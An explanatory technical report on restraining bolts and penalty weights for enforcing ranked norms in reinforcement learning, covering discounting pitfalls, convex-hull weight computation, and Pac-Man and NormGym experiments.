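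Extra knowledge about the environment also makes learning possible. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) assumes a simulator and a known lower limit on every non-zero transition probability. If that limit is 1%, an agent that tries an action 459 times without seeing a particular outcome can be 99% sure that the outcome cannot happen. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying the rule, then chooses the policy that minimises a cost function among those that reach this maximum, so it never uses a discounted count.

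Restraining bolts often allow a simpler solution, because designers usually train the agent in episodes. If every episode ends within a known number of steps, it is clear by then whether the agent has followed the rule, and the designer can leave violations undiscounted (γ = 1). The agent may then need the number of remaining steps in its state, since the best action can depend on it.

### Rules that require something again and again

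Discounting causes a different error when a rule requires an event to keep recurring. Suppose that the robot must check in with the caretaker again and again for ever, and the bolt pays 1 per check-in. On its own floor, the robot can check in at every second step without fail. It could instead take a lift to a floor where it can check in at every step, but the lift works only with probability α and otherwise traps the robot for good. If the first check-in comes at the same time either way and counts in full, the two choices are worth

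1 / (1 − γ²) for staying, and α / (1 − γ) for the lift.

At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.6 these are 5.26 and 6. The robot takes the lift and keeps the rule with probability 0.6, although it could have kept it with certainty. The example is adapted from *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023). The formulas give α > 1 / (1 + γ) as the condition for the wrong choice, whereas the paper gives α > 1/2 for any γ. The two conditions agree only as γ approaches 1. A higher γ lowers the threshold and so makes this error more likely. At γ = 0.5 the robot would take the lift only if α exceeded two thirds.

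Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies γ once per visit to an accepting state of the automaton instead of once per step. The first check-in is worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however long the robot takes between them, so the total depends only on whether the check-ins continue. Staying is then worth 1 / (1 − γ) = 10 and the lift is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot stays.

An error remains for runs that make many visits and then fail. A run that fails after ten visits earns 1 − γ¹⁰ of what a successful run earns, which is 65% at γ = 0.9 and 9.6% at γ = 0.99. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest eventual-discounting value falls short of the best achievable probability by at most

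2 × ln(1/γ) × m,

where m is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that fail. In the lift example m is zero, so the choice is right at any γ. With finitely many states and actions m is finite, but the designer does not know it in advance. With infinitely many policies it can be infinite, because some may satisfy the rule for an arbitrarily long time before they fail.

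Eventual discounting does not help with the corridor rule. The automaton for "never enter" is in its accepting state at every step until the first violation, so counting accepting visits is the same as counting steps until then. Plan B makes about 49 accepting visits before it fails. At γ = 0.99, the bound then permits a loss of 0.98 in the probability of satisfying the rule, which is almost no guarantee.

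Eventual discounting also gives the agent no reason to hurry, since a check-in after a million steps is worth as much as one now. It complicates learning too. On a loop of states with no accepting visit, the discount factor is 1 and the reward is 0, so the value equation reduces to "value = value", which any number satisfies. A learner that starts with too high an estimate for the loop may never correct it.

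Voloshin and colleagues trained agents in four simulated environments, including a driving task, and judged from the agents' paths that they followed the rules. The experiments do not show how much eventual discounting contributed, because the comparison agents also used it and lacked only a separate technique for reusing experience.

### Average reward instead of discounted reward

A designer can also drop discounting and have the agent maximise its average reward per step over an endless run. If the bolt fines the robot 1 at every step after its first violation, the long-run average fine equals the probability of ever breaking the rule. The average fines for plans A, B and C are then 0.5, 1 and 0.2. Alur and colleagues prove that average rewards of this kind give the right optimal policies for any prohibition and for any goal of reaching a state. The fine has to continue for ever, because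 a single fine for each violation would average zero under all three plans, which each break the rule only finitely often.

Recurring duties are harder. Alur and colleagues show that no average-reward automaton works for "b again and again" in every environment if its only input is whether b is true. Such an automaton has to reward frequent occurrences of b more than rare ones, even though both satisfy the rule, so an agent may accept a small risk of failure to make b occur more often. They left open whether an automaton with more information could succeed, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that one can, for every LTL formula. This automaton also receives the agent's states and actions, and records every transition that has occurred so far. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows a loop that satisfies the rule according to this record,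 and stops if the agent leaves the loop. The resulting automaton is exponentially large.

The same paper proves that an agent can learn the optimal policy by solving a series of discounted problems, with γ = 1 − 1/k in round k and a shrinking margin of error. From some round onwards, every policy it finds is optimal. But the agent cannot detect when it has reached that round, which is consistent with the impossibility result of Yang and colleagues.

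*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) argues for average reward in tasks that never restart, because algorithms learn slowly and can become unstable when γ is close to 1. Its method first maximises the probability of satisfying the rule and then the average task reward. The method covers only rules whose satisfaction does not depend on how a run begins. This excludes "never enter the corridor", which a single early entry breaks permanently. The nearest rule it could handle is "eventually stay out for good", which permits any finite number of entries.

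### Separate discount factors for task and rule

γ is usually part of the task, so a designer may want to keep it and give violations their own, higher discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how using two discount factors can make an agent keep putting off its own plan. Each day, an agent chooses between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever is worth 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three outcomes.

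The same can happen with a restraining bolt. Suppose that at every step the robot can break the rule for a task gain of 2 and a fine of 1, with a factor of 0.9 for the task and 0.99 for the fines. Seen from the start, a violation at step t is worth

2 × 0.9^t − 0.99^t,

which is positive up to step 7 and negative afterwards. The best plan breaks the rule eight times and then stops, for a total of about 3.7. But an agent that compares the two actions afresh at each step always sees a gain of 2 against a fine of 1. It breaks the rule for ever and scores 20 − 100 = −80, when simply obeying would have scored 0.

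A fine above 2 removes the problem here, because breaking the rule then brings a net loss at every step. More generally, in a finite product where the rule's discount factor is at least as high as the task's, the fine never shrinks relative to the task reward over time, and a large enough weight still makes the agent put the rule first. If the rule has the lower discount factor, no finite weight is enough. For example, with the two factors exchanged, a fine of 100 against the same gain of 2 deters the robot only until step 41, and every later violation brings a net gain when valued from the start.

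Below the threshold weight, standard algorithms lose their guarantee. Q-learning assumes one reward and one discount factor, which ensures that some optimal policy depends only on the current state. A designer can keep separate value estimates, each with its own discount factor, and choose actions by their weighted sum, but the result may be the agent that scores −80. Pitis proves that no single reward and discount factor on the original states can consistently combine objectives whose discount factors differ. He proposes enlarging the state with one extra parameter per objective. For the bolt, adding the number of steps so far would be enough, but the agent would have many more states to learn about.

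In practice, Shah and colleagues discount the two rewards separately and use eventual discounting only for the constraint reward, so the constraint gains influence as a run goes on. With both discount factors at 0.99, a third accepting visit at step 500 counts nearly 150 times as much, relative to the task reward at that step, as it would based on the weight alone.

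## Can the right weights be computed?

An algorithm can compute the weights if the environment is small and the designer knows its transition probabilities. Neufeld and colleagues published one in 2025 as part of the ordered normative restraining bolt, a new version of the bolt. The designer still writes a violation formula for each norm, but ranks the norms instead of setting a penalty for each. The algorithm then finds penalties under which the optimal policy gives the norms strict priority in ranked order, with the task reward last.

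Each norm's reward of −1 per violation becomes a separate objective, and so does the task reward. A policy therefore has one value for each objective. For the delivery robot, the (norm, task) values are (−3.99, 34.2) for the policy that goes through the corridor and (0, 14.9) for the policy that takes the legal route.

Linear scalarisation turns such a list into one number by multiplying each component by a weight and summing. With a weight of r on the norm and 1 on the task, the corridor is worth 34.2 − 3.99r. This equals the summed reward under a bolt that fines each entry r, so choosing the fines is the same problem as choosing the weights.

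### Policies that some weights make optimal

Some policies are not optimal under any weights. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) gives the example of a guinea pig that can eat at one of four places in a maze. The places offer (hay, carrot) amounts of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). None of the others has more of both foods than the last place, yet no weighting of hay against carrot makes the last place the best choice. It comes closest with weights of 0.6 on hay and 0.4 on carrot, which make it worth 0.58 and two of the others worth 0.60.

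The convex hull of policies is the set of policies that have the highest weighted sum for at least one choice of weights. In the maze it contains three of the four options. If the policy a designer wants is not on the hull, no weights will produce it.

Strict priority avoids this problem. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, prove that in a finite problem the hull contains the best policies for every ranking of the objectives. They extend the finite-threshold result for a single rule by combining all the lower-ranked objectives into one weighted sum, then finding a weight for the top objective large enough to outweigh that sum.

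### Convex hull value iteration

Neufeld and his co-authors find the hull with an algorithm by Barrett and Narayanan called convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each action in each state, and repeatedly updates it from the best number in the states that may come next. The hull version stores a set of value lists instead, one for each way of continuing that is best under some weights. To update the set for action a in state s, the algorithm does the following:

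1. For each possible next state, it pools the lists stored there for all actions.
2. It drops every list that is not best under any weights.
3. It multiplies the remaining lists by γ and by the probability of reaching that state.
4. It adds one list from each next state, in every combination, and again drops the lists that are never best.
5. It adds the immediate rewards for taking a in s.

The algorithm repeats this for all states and actions until the lists stop changing. The designer can then find the optimal policy for any weights by choosing, in each state, the action whose stored list has the highest weighted sum.

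Suppose that the robot's first step from the mail room takes it to a junction with probability 0.8 and into a lift with probability 0.2. Three plans are available at the junction:

- the corridor, worth (−1, 8)
- the legal route, worth (0, 6)
- a slippery side passage, from which the robot slides into the corridor half the time, worth (−0.5, 6.5)

The side passage beats the legal route only if r is below 1 and beats the corridor only if r is above 3, so the algorithm drops it. At γ = 0.95, the algorithm multiplies the other two lists by 0.95 × 0.8, which gives (−0.76, 6.08) and (0, 4.56). The only plan from the lift is worth (0, 5), which becomes (0, 0.95) when multiplied by 0.95 × 0.2. Adding this to each of the two lists gives (−0.76, 7.03) and (0, 5.51), which the algorithm stores for the step if the step itself earns nothing.

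Penalties are always positive, so the designer needs only the part of the hull with positive weights. Barrett and Narayanan estimate that each such restriction halves the work of computing a hull, on average.

### The linear program

Once the hull is complete, the designer sorts its policies by the ranking and takes the top one, π*. The remaining step is to find the smallest weights that make π* optimal. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the conditions are linear:

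minimise r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

subject to w · V(π*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π on the hull, in every state,

and rᵢ > 0 for every norm i.

Here w is the list of weights (r₁, …, r_N, 1), V(π) is the list of values of policy π, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. The small positive number ε is the margin by which the weighted sum for π* must exceed the one for π.

For the delivery robot, the hull from the mail room contains two policies and there is one unknown weight. The condition is

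14.9 ≥ 34.2 − 3.99r + ε,

so the smallest solution is r = (19.3 + ε) / 3.99. With ε = 0.1 this is 4.86. With ε = 0 it would be the familiar threshold of 4.83, where the two policies tie and an optimal policy could still use the corridor. A larger ε leaves more room for imperfect learning. At ε = 5 the weight rises to about 6.09, and the corridor is then worth 5 less than the legal route.

Neufeld and his co-authors point out that the program needs conditions only for the states in which a run can start, which makes it much smaller. Those conditions are enough for an agent that follows its policy from the start, but not for one that ends up somewhere unplanned. Suppose someone sets the robot down one step from the corridor's entrance. From there, the office is 4 steps away through the corridor and 11 by the legal route, so the fine has to exceed about 6.45 to keep the robot out of the corridor.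 With a fine of 5, which is enough from the mail room, it would take the corridor.

### Ethical weights

The method grew out of work on teaching agents moral values. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) give an agent a task reward, a penalty for breaking norms and a bonus for praiseworthy acts. They multiply the penalty and the bonus by a single "ethical weight". They prove that some finite weight makes every optimal policy ethical if the decision problem is finite and at least one policy keeps all the norms while earning the largest possible bonus. They summarize the second condition with the philosophical principle "ought implies can".

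In their example, an agent finds garbage blocking its way. It loses 10 for throwing the garbage at another agent and gains 10 for putting it in a bin. Three policies are on the hull:

| What the agent does with the garbage | Task value | Ethical value | Ethical weights for which this is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws it without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent, but does not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
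| Takes it to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

With a single ethical weight, the designer can skip the linear program. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparing the two hull policies with the highest ethical values is enough. In the table, the last two rows give the threshold of 0.7, as (2.27 − 0.59) / 2.4. In the 2022 version of the game, the reward for using the bin is 1 instead of 10, which raises the threshold to 7. The agent needs a weighted reward of 7 for using the bin in both versions, so an ethical weight means little without the size of the reward it multiplies.

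With several ranked values, comparing two policies is not enough, so the 2023 paper by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduces the linear program. Its example is a simulated car that should avoid pedestrians first, then avoid bumpy ground, and then reach its destination. The hull contains 14 policies. The program returned weights of 0.55 for safety, 0.75 for comfort and 1 for the task, so safety has the smallest weight although it ranks first. With these weights, the best policy hits no pedestrians and no bumps, and its task value is 6, compared with 10 for a car that considers only its destination. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) report that the car's behaviour changes when the designer reorders the values.

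The 2023 program minimises the weighted value of the chosen policy, whereas Neufeld and his co-authors minimise the sum of the weights. This change matters when the weights apply to penalties. The ethical car commits no violations, so its weighted value is 6 whatever the other two weights are, and minimising that value does not identify the smallest weights. If the chosen policy cannot avoid breaking some norm, raising that norm's weight lowers the policy's value, so the 2023 program may have no finite solution.

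### What the merchant's weights show

Neufeld and his co-authors computed weights for three sets of norms in the merchant's world:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| **Conflicting norms** | |
| Reach the market before sunset (ranked first) | 15.5 |
| Stay out of dangerous areas | 57.5 |
| **A duty and its fallback** | |
| Stay out of dangerous areas | 2.9 |
| Give up all goods when attacked there | 67.7 |
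| **A ban with a permission** | |
| Take no wood | 88.1 |
| Permission to take wood while carrying none | −88.1 |

The first pair conflicts because every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. When only the ban on entering dangerous areas applied, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms in force, it crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market in time and went around a second dangerous area. Ciabattoni and Neufeld note in Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) that crossing the second area would have let it collect more resources.

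The deadline ranks above the ban, but its weight is about a quarter as large. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the merchant can stay at home, which earns nothing and misses the deadline. It can also cross one dangerous area and earn 40, or cross two and earn 90. Ignoring discounting and setting ε = 1, the program has two conditions. Crossing one area has to beat crossing two:

40 − r(danger) ≥ 90 − 2 × r(danger) + 1, so r(danger) ≥ 51.

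It also has to beat staying at home:

40 − r(danger) ≥ −r(deadline) + 1, so r(deadline) ≥ r(danger) − 39.

The smallest weights are 51 for danger and 12 for the deadline. The danger weight has to outweigh the extra 50 that the merchant can earn in the second area. The deadline weight can be small because the merchant already earns 40 for reaching the market. If the merchant earned 40 less on each route to the market, the deadline weight would have to be 52. As with the pacifist merchant's fines, the weights reflect how much the merchant can gain by breaking each norm rather than how the norms are ranked.

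With a single norm, a designer can overestimate the weight as a safety margin without changing the optimal policy, but when norms conflict, this is true only of the top-ranked one. If the designer raises the danger weight from 51 to 60 and leaves the deadline weight at 12, crossing is worth −20 and staying at home −12, so the merchant stays at home. Multiplying both original weights by ten has the same effect, because crossing is then worth −470 and staying −120. The reward of 40 covered the difference between the two original penalties, but it is too small to cover the difference in either of these cases. The published weights probably depend on the task reward in the same way, since the penalty for missing the deadline once is at most 15.5 and the penalty for a step in a dangerous area is up to 57.5.

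The weight of the ban on dangerous areas also drops from 57.5 in the first set to 2.9 in the second, probably because of the fallback norm. A merchant that enters a dangerous area under the second set has to give up its goods or be fined 67.7, so it has much less to gain there. These two norms do not conflict, and their ranking does not affect the weights. The same researchers had earlier used fines of 5 and 120, which they found by trial and error.

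In the third set, the permission takes effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree it came to, took wood from a second tree once the permission was in force, and then took no more.

Nearly equal weights can sometimes reproduce a strict ranking of rules, although engineers often assume that a higher-ranked rule needs a much larger weight. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, tested this assumption on a simulated self-driving vehicle that puts safety rules above legal rules and legal rules above comfort. The vehicle plans a short stretch of driving at a time by minimising a weighted sum of costs, and does not use reinforcement learning. The usual weights for the three levels were 100, 10 and 1. The researchers used a linear program to find weights that reproduce the strict ranking, and these were nearly equal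 across the levels in nine of eleven types of driving scenario.

### The cost of computing the hull

Computing the weights 15.5 and 57.5 for two norms on a small grid took about 2.5 hours on one processor core, with up to 256 GB of memory. Neufeld et al. describe the other two cases as fairly trivial, but say that finding the weights generally requires a lot of computation.

In the worst case every deterministic policy is on the hull, and the number of these policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The states are those of the product, so each added norm multiplies their number by the size of its automaton. Each norm also adds an objective, which slows every hull operation. Real hulls can be far smaller. Barrett and Narayanan found only six policies worth keeping when they tested their algorithm on a game in which an agent fetches two resources past two enemies. That game later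 inspired the merchant's world.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how the cost grows on artificial grids with one dimension per objective and seven positions along each dimension:

| Objectives | States | Time to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

From the first row to the last, the number of states grows by a factor of 343 and the time by a factor of about 3,000. Solving the linear program took less than a hundredth of a second even with seven objectives, so a faster solver would not help. The method is harder to apply with several agents. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) reports that researchers had to shrink a resource-gathering game to a 3-by-4 grid with two agents before they could compute its weight exactly.

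Convex hull value iteration also needs the environment's transition probabilities. A designer who has used them to compute the hull already knows the best policy and could give it to the agent directly. The weights are more useful when other people will train the agents. Mayoral-Macau argues that a designer can build the right weight into an environment once, and anyone who trains an agent there will get aligned behaviour, whichever learning algorithm they use. But this works only if their agents have the same task reward that the designer used to compute the weight.

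### When the designer has to compute the weights again

The delivery robot's threshold rises in proportion to its reward per parcel, so after a large enough rise, a weight from the old linear program no longer enforces the rule. A new shortcut on the map can have the same effect. The amount of work needed to update the weights depends on what has changed:

- **The designer suspends or restores a norm.** The hull stays the same. The designer sets the weight of a suspended norm to zero and may have to solve the linear program again for the others.
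- **The ranking changes.** The hull already contains the best policy for the new ranking, so the designer only has to select that policy and solve the linear program again.
- **The designer adds a new norm.** Its automaton enlarges the product and its violations are a new objective, so the designer has to recompute the hull.
- **The environment, the task reward or γ changes.** The designer has to recompute the hull.

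Hajieghrary and his co-authors found that no single set of weights was valid at every moment they sampled during a drive, and that the typical set had failed by the next sample. Their planner solves a new optimisation problem each time it replans. A bolt's weights instead cover a whole policy in one environment, so they should stay valid for longer if that environment doesn't change.

Suspending a norm can also leave the agent with a policy that is no longer the best. Neufeld and co-authors have the agent keep a separate value estimate for each norm, so it can drop a norm without retraining by leaving that estimate out of the sum. However, the remaining estimates still describe a policy that obeys the suspended norm. Suppose a shortcut leads through two forbidden doors and the designer lifts the ban on both. The robot's estimate for entering the first door is based on turning back at the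 second, so entering appears to bring no gain and the robot keeps taking the long way round. It needs further training, or the stored hull, to find the shortcut.

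## How are weights found in deep learning, and what does too large a weight cost?

The exact algorithm for computing penalties is far too slow for a video game, so in their Pac-Man study, Neufeld and colleagues train agents under many penalties and keep those that give the best results. The choice of penalty then also depends on how well the agents train. A penalty that is large enough for an optimal policy may still be a bad choice for a neural network that has to learn one.

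### Pac-Man with automaton states

The game takes place in a small maze with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and loses 1 for each step. It earns 500 for clearing the maze and loses 500 if a ghost catches it, which ends the game. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for a while, for 200 points each.

The agent's network receives 83 numbers that describe the game, such as the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food. It also receives one input for every state of every automaton, set to 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 if not. The network therefore has all the information in the product state without anyone having to list the product's states. In a second version, the network processes the screen image and combines the result with the same automaton inputs. Neufeld and colleagues trained both versions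 with deep Q-networks (DQN), and also trained the first with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

For each set of norms they ran 100 trials, with penalties between 50 and 5,000. A search program used the results of earlier trials to choose penalties for later ones. In each trial they trained five agents, let each play 1,000 games, and scored the average result with a metric that combines game score and violations. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search that trains every agent for that long takes about 2,500 core-hours. The exact algorithm took 2.5 core-hours in the merchant's much smaller world.

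As a check, they also ran the search in the merchant's world. The penalties differed from those of the exact algorithm, which looks for the smallest ones that work, but the merchant learned the same policy.

### The price of compliance and failed learning

Without any rules, DQN agents ate 3.71 ghosts per game and scored 1,490 on average. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, and the search set the penalty for breaking it at 1,637. Under that penalty, the agents ate 0.009 ghosts per game and scored 869.

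Compliance accounts for the whole loss of 621 points, since 3.71 ghosts at 200 points each are worth 742. The vegan agents therefore earned about 120 points more from the rest of the game than the agents without rules. Most of this came from winning 93% of games instead of 84%, since turning a defeat into a win is worth at least 1,000 points.

A harder set adds a "hungry" norm, which ranks above the vegan norm and requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The best an agent can do while playing the full game is to eat exactly one ghost. The maximum score of 1,795 includes 800 points for four ghosts, so an agent can score at most about 995 if it eats none and 1,195 if it eats one.

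| Norms | Approximate ceiling | DQN score (games won) | PPO score (games won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,795 | 1,490 (84%) | 1,498 (85%) |
| Vegan | 995 | 869 (93%) | 839 (89%) |
| Hungry and vegan | 1,195 | 44 (18%) | 909 (82%) |
| Hungry, vegan, and stop for a turn after eating a ghost | 1,194 | 856 (77%) | 1,030 (90%) |

With the two conflicting norms, the ceiling falls by 600 points and PPO's score by 590, so compliance again accounts for roughly all of PPO's loss. DQN's score falls by 1,446 points, about 850 of which are due to failed learning. The DQN agents also complied poorly, missing the hungry deadline in 41% of games, compared with 4% for PPO.

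The last row of the table also suggests that the training was at fault. It adds a third norm to the same two, with its own penalties, and DQN won 77% of games. Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties for the conflicting pair by training PPO agents, then reused those penalties for DQN. Penalties that suit one learning algorithm may not suit another, even with the same game and norms.

The DQN agents also obeyed both norms in an odd way: in many games their score never reached 100, so the deadline never came. On average, they missed the deadline in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%, so in at least half of all games they ate no ghost and broke neither norm. This is possible only if the score stayed below 100 in those games.

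Agents that learned from screen images kept the vegan norm just as well, eating 0.0009 ghosts per game. But training from images produced no good policies for any set of norms that combined the hungry norm with others. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between missing a ghost and receiving the penalty at 100 points, which makes the connection hard to learn when another penalty discourages eating ghosts at all.

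For the vegan norm, two competing methods that plan with an abstract model of the game had more violations than the bolt, 0.06 and 0.19 per game, and scored slightly lower. The bolt needed no such model but required more training steps.

### The scoring metric and its base

The search needs a single number to decide which trial went best. Neufeld and colleagues use

(average score) / (maximum score) + the sum, over all norms, of b^w × (share of possible violations avoided).

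Here w is the norm's rank, where 1 is the lowest, and norms can share a rank. The base b sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it, and the searches used b = 10.

The idea comes from a theorem that Sherali and Soyster proved in 1983. Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev state it for linear programs in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*. If the objectives have a strict order of priority, there is a finite number M such that weighting each objective M times as much as the next gives the same solution as strict priority. The reason is similar to the one for the finite threshold weight. A linear program has finitely many corner solutions, and any corner that is worse under strict priority falls short by a fixed amount on the first objective where it differs from the best corner. A large enough M makes that shortfall outweigh any gains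 on lower-priority objectives.

Suppose that two policies have the following results, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Top norm | Lower norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Strict priority selects A because it is slightly better on the top norm. At b = 10, the metric scores A at 100.6 and B at 103.5, so it selects B. It selects A only when b exceeds about 39.7.

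Cococcioni and colleagues warn that finding a suitable M can take longer than solving the original problem one objective at a time. Neufeld and colleagues don't need to find such a value, because they deliberately choose a b too small for strict priority.

The metric is itself a weighted sum, so it corresponds to a particular set of penalties. Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts, and at b = 10 each one lowers the metric by 10 / 4 = 2.5. Multiplying this by the maximum score gives a penalty of about 4,490 per ghost. Apart from discounting, an optimal policy under that penalty would maximise the metric, so no search would be necessary. The search produced a penalty of 1,637, probably because several penalties led to nearly the same behaviour or because the networks learned better with a smaller one. For the hungry norm, the corresponding penalty is about 180,000, far outside the search range.

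The trials are also noisy. Neufeld and colleagues tested a second pair of penalties for a set that combines the hungry norm with a ban on eating only orange ghosts. With DQN, the second pair reduced missed deadlines from 0.17 to 0.08 per game and orange ghosts eaten from 0.21 to 0.05, while the score fell by only about 40 points. The second pair is clearly better by the metric, at about 102.6 against 92.4. So either the search never included that pair, or its evaluation from a sample of five agents was inaccurate.

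### The car that never leaves the garage

Strict priority can stop an agent from working at all, as happened with the delivery robot when every route was wet, which is why Neufeld and colleagues reject it. In their example, a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions never leaves the garage, because any trip carries some risk. They conclude that norms need some margin for error.

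Their evidence comes from varying b for the set with the hungry norm and the ban on orange ghosts. Using trials they had already run, they worked out which penalties would have been best at each b. Raising b only slightly improved compliance with the hungry norm, which ranks higher, and led to many more violations of the ban. The score rose a little because the agents ate more ghosts.

This follows from the exchange rate that b sets. Pac-Man can miss the deadline once per game and eat two orange ghosts, so preventing one missed deadline counts as much as preventing 2b orange ghosts from being eaten, which is 20 ghosts at b = 10 and 200 at b = 100. With a large b, even a tiny improvement in meeting the deadline justifies giving up most compliance with the lower norm.

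Whether that trade-off is bad depends on what the norms are for. Missing a deadline in Pac-Man harms nobody, so accepting a missed deadline in exchange for something else seems sensible. But suppose the building's management closed the corridor because the floor may collapse under the delivery robot and injure people below. If the robot can't leave the mail room without some risk of sliding into the corridor, the management may well want it to stay in the mail room. For a rule like this, refusing to work is the correct result, and using a softer metric would hide the problem by producing a policy that takes the risk.

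Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, distinguish preferences from non-negotiable requirements. A penalty suits a preference, which a designer would trade against performance. A requirement needs a stated limit, and a solution that exceeds it is unacceptable however well it performs. In their example, a model for a phone or other device cannot ship if it exceeds the device's memory limit.

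In the garage example, people who let a car onto the road accept some risk of a collision, so they don't require zero collisions. They could state the risk they accept as a limit, such as a maximum number of collisions per million kilometres, and the car could leave the garage whenever it met that limit. The base b also allows some risk, but the amount is hard to see because it depends on the range of scores and on how many violations are possible.

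A small b doesn't reliably rule out policies that avoid violations by failing at the task, either. In Pac-Man with the hungry and vegan norms, an agent that lets a ghost catch it at once breaks neither norm, because it eats no ghost and never reaches 100 points. At b = 10 it scores about 109.7 on the metric, while the PPO agents that won 82% of their games score 104.3. The PPO agents would score higher only if b were below about 2.3. The search didn't select this policy, but only because no trial produced it. A better remedy than adjusting b would be to rewrite the hungry norm so that ending the game without eating a ghost also violates it.

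### Why a penalty can harm learning

In a finite problem with one rule, once the penalty exceeds the threshold, raising it further does not change which policy is optimal. The theorem does not cover how an agent finds that policy, and a large penalty can make finding it harder in several ways.

One problem is exploration. Suppose that the delivery robot begins by moving at random. It delivers a parcel in one run out of a hundred and blunders into the closed corridor in one run out of five. Ignoring discounting, a run of random movement then earns

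0.01 × 10 − 0.2 × P

on average, while standing still earns 0. Moving looks worse than standing still once P exceeds 0.5, although the penalty has to exceed 4.83 to enforce the rule. At P = 5 the average is −0.9, and at P = 200 it is −39.9. An agent that shifts towards whatever has earned more so far will move less and less, and may stop before it ever finds the legal route. Q-learning with a table of values would eventually find the route if it kept trying every action, but that can take a very long time.

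A large penalty also magnifies the errors that a network's estimates always contain. If a Pac-Man agent overestimates its chance of eating a ghost by one percentage point, a penalty of 1,637 lowers its estimate of a move's value by about 16 points, which is more than a food pellet is worth. At a penalty of 5,000, the error is 50 points. The differences in value between good and bad ways of collecting food stay the same size, so the larger errors make them harder to detect.

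Sparse rewards make both problems worse. The Pac-Man agent earns points every few steps, so it regularly gets evidence that moving brings reward, and its win rate rose under the vegan norm. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal has no early rewards to offset the penalties.

### Agents that learned to wait

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café, that follows a hidden and arbitrary norm. The newcomer has two goals, for example to order at the counter and then leave by a certain door. Most of the study concerns language models, but it also includes DQN agents, one for each of 50 norms, each trained for a million steps.

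An agent earned 10 for each goal and lost 0.1 per step, 5 per collision with another agent and 20 per violation of the norm. The penalty of 20 cancels the reward for both goals and exceeds anything the agent could save with a shorter route. A reward-maximising agent therefore never prefers a path that breaks the norm to a compliant path that reaches the same goals.

Li and colleagues then trained a second group of agents without the penalties for violations and collisions. In the table, task success is the share of goals the agents reached, and joint success is the share of runs in which they reached both goals without a violation. Both measures come from new runs in the café where the agents trained.

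| Network | Penalties | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Fully connected | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

With the fully connected network, penalties cut task success by almost 90 percentage points and raised joint success by two runs out of 150.

The agents with penalties spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the runs they did nothing else. Even with the penalty of 20 for a violation, waiting was not the best policy, and the agents had failed to learn better ones. An agent that waits for all 100 steps of a test run loses 10. If it reached both goals in 30 steps, it would earn 17 with no violation and lose only 3 with one.

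Li and colleagues removed the norm and collision penalties together, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the norm penalty. Even the agents penalized for collisions had at least one in about 64% of test runs. Avoiding collisions with other agents may explain much of the waiting.

The agents also had no automaton. Some norms depend on earlier events, such as a rule that the newcomer must visit a certain zone before sitting down, and the network's input did not record whether the newcomer had done so. Neither network achieved any joint success on norms about procedure or coordination with others. The best results, 33% and 44%, were for norms that depend only on which cell the agent enters. A restraining bolt would supply the missing history, so an agent with one might do better on some of the norms that depend on it.

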